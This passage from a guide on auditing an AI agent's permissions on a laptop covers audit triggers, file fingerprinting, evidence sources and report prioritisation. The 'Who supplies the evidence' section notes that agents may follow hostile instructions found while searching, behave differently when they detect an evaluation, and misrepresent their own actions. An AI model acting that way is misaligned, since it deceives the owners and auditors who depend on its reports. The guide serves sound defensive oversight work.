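| New permission rule, including an "always allow" answer | Everything the rule matches |
| New sign-in, connected app or credential file | Rights, expiry and revocation |
| New kind of task | Which permissions are unnecessary |
| Departure or change of role of the person who granted a permission | Every grant that depends on that person |
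| Incident or failed boundary test | Everything within reach of the affected part |
| A date set in advance | Remote tools, permitted websites and open questions |

The owner will notice some of these changes, such as a new sign-in, but not others. For example, the operator of a remote tool can alter it after approval, and a permitted website can add an upload function. Only the check on the set date can catch changes like these. If the owner checks every 90 days and a change is equally likely on any day, it will go unnoticed for 45 days on average.

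Software can shorten this delay for changes on the laptop itself. It could store a fingerprint of each settings file and extension, then warn the owner when a file or extension no longer matches its fingerprint. It would have to keep the fingerprints where the agent can't change them. This check would not detect changes to the online accounts.

### Who supplies the evidence

An agent can draft much of this report, since it can read settings files quickly and explain them in plain language. But it should not be the only source, because it may overlook a file, follow hostile instructions it finds while searching, or describe its own actions wrongly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently when they detect an evaluation and may misrepresent what they have done. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports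 against the logs, and having third parties conduct regular reviews.

The maker of an agent knows the product best, but it also has a commercial interest in a favourable audit result. Anthropic has published many of its own failures, but outside researchers found some of the most important ones.

Outside auditors can have interests of their own. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which areas of AI security matter most. Frameworks for agents' permissions came third, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits, and they could benefit if others follow the paper's recommendations. Another co-founded a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents. The paper discloses these interests. RAND, the research organisation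 where several other authors work, had reviewers with no such stake check the paper for signs of bias.

An audit by a laptop's owner can't be completely independent, and the owner is unlikely to hire an auditor. But the owner can still check where the evidence for each entry came from. The maker's documentation is good evidence of how a setting should work, but not that it works on this laptop. To show that it works, the owner needs a record from another source, such as the operating system's error message, the webmail service's list of connected apps or the test site's visitor log. An entry supported only by the agent's own report belongs among the open questions.

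### Keeping the report readable

The completed report for one small setup with five sources of access has 55 entries, not counting combinations. With 20 sources, it would have 220. An owner who stops reading after the first screen may get no benefit from the report. The agencies describe a similar problem with agents' logs, which can be so long and repetitive that people struggle to extract anything useful from them.

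Shortening the full report would make it less reliable, because auditors and investigators need the details. The one-page version leaves the full report intact, but somebody has to choose what it includes, and a poor choice could hide the worst problem. The agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate, because an attacker can change it.

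A simple rule, based mostly on the other two, could put a permission on the first page if it allows serious harm that the owner could not undo, if nobody knowingly granted it, or if a boundary test failed. In the example, the webmail session, the file tool, the calendar server and the cloud credential would go on that page. The shell would too, until the owner turns off its network access and backs up the folders it can write to. Ordinary details, such as which command converts a PDF, would stay in the full report.

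The rule would work less well for a company, where hundreds of permissions might qualify. An operator could list each shared problem once, with the number of affected laptops, and send employees only the entries they can act on. An employee can remove a personal extension, for example, but only an administrator can replace a key that every laptop uses.
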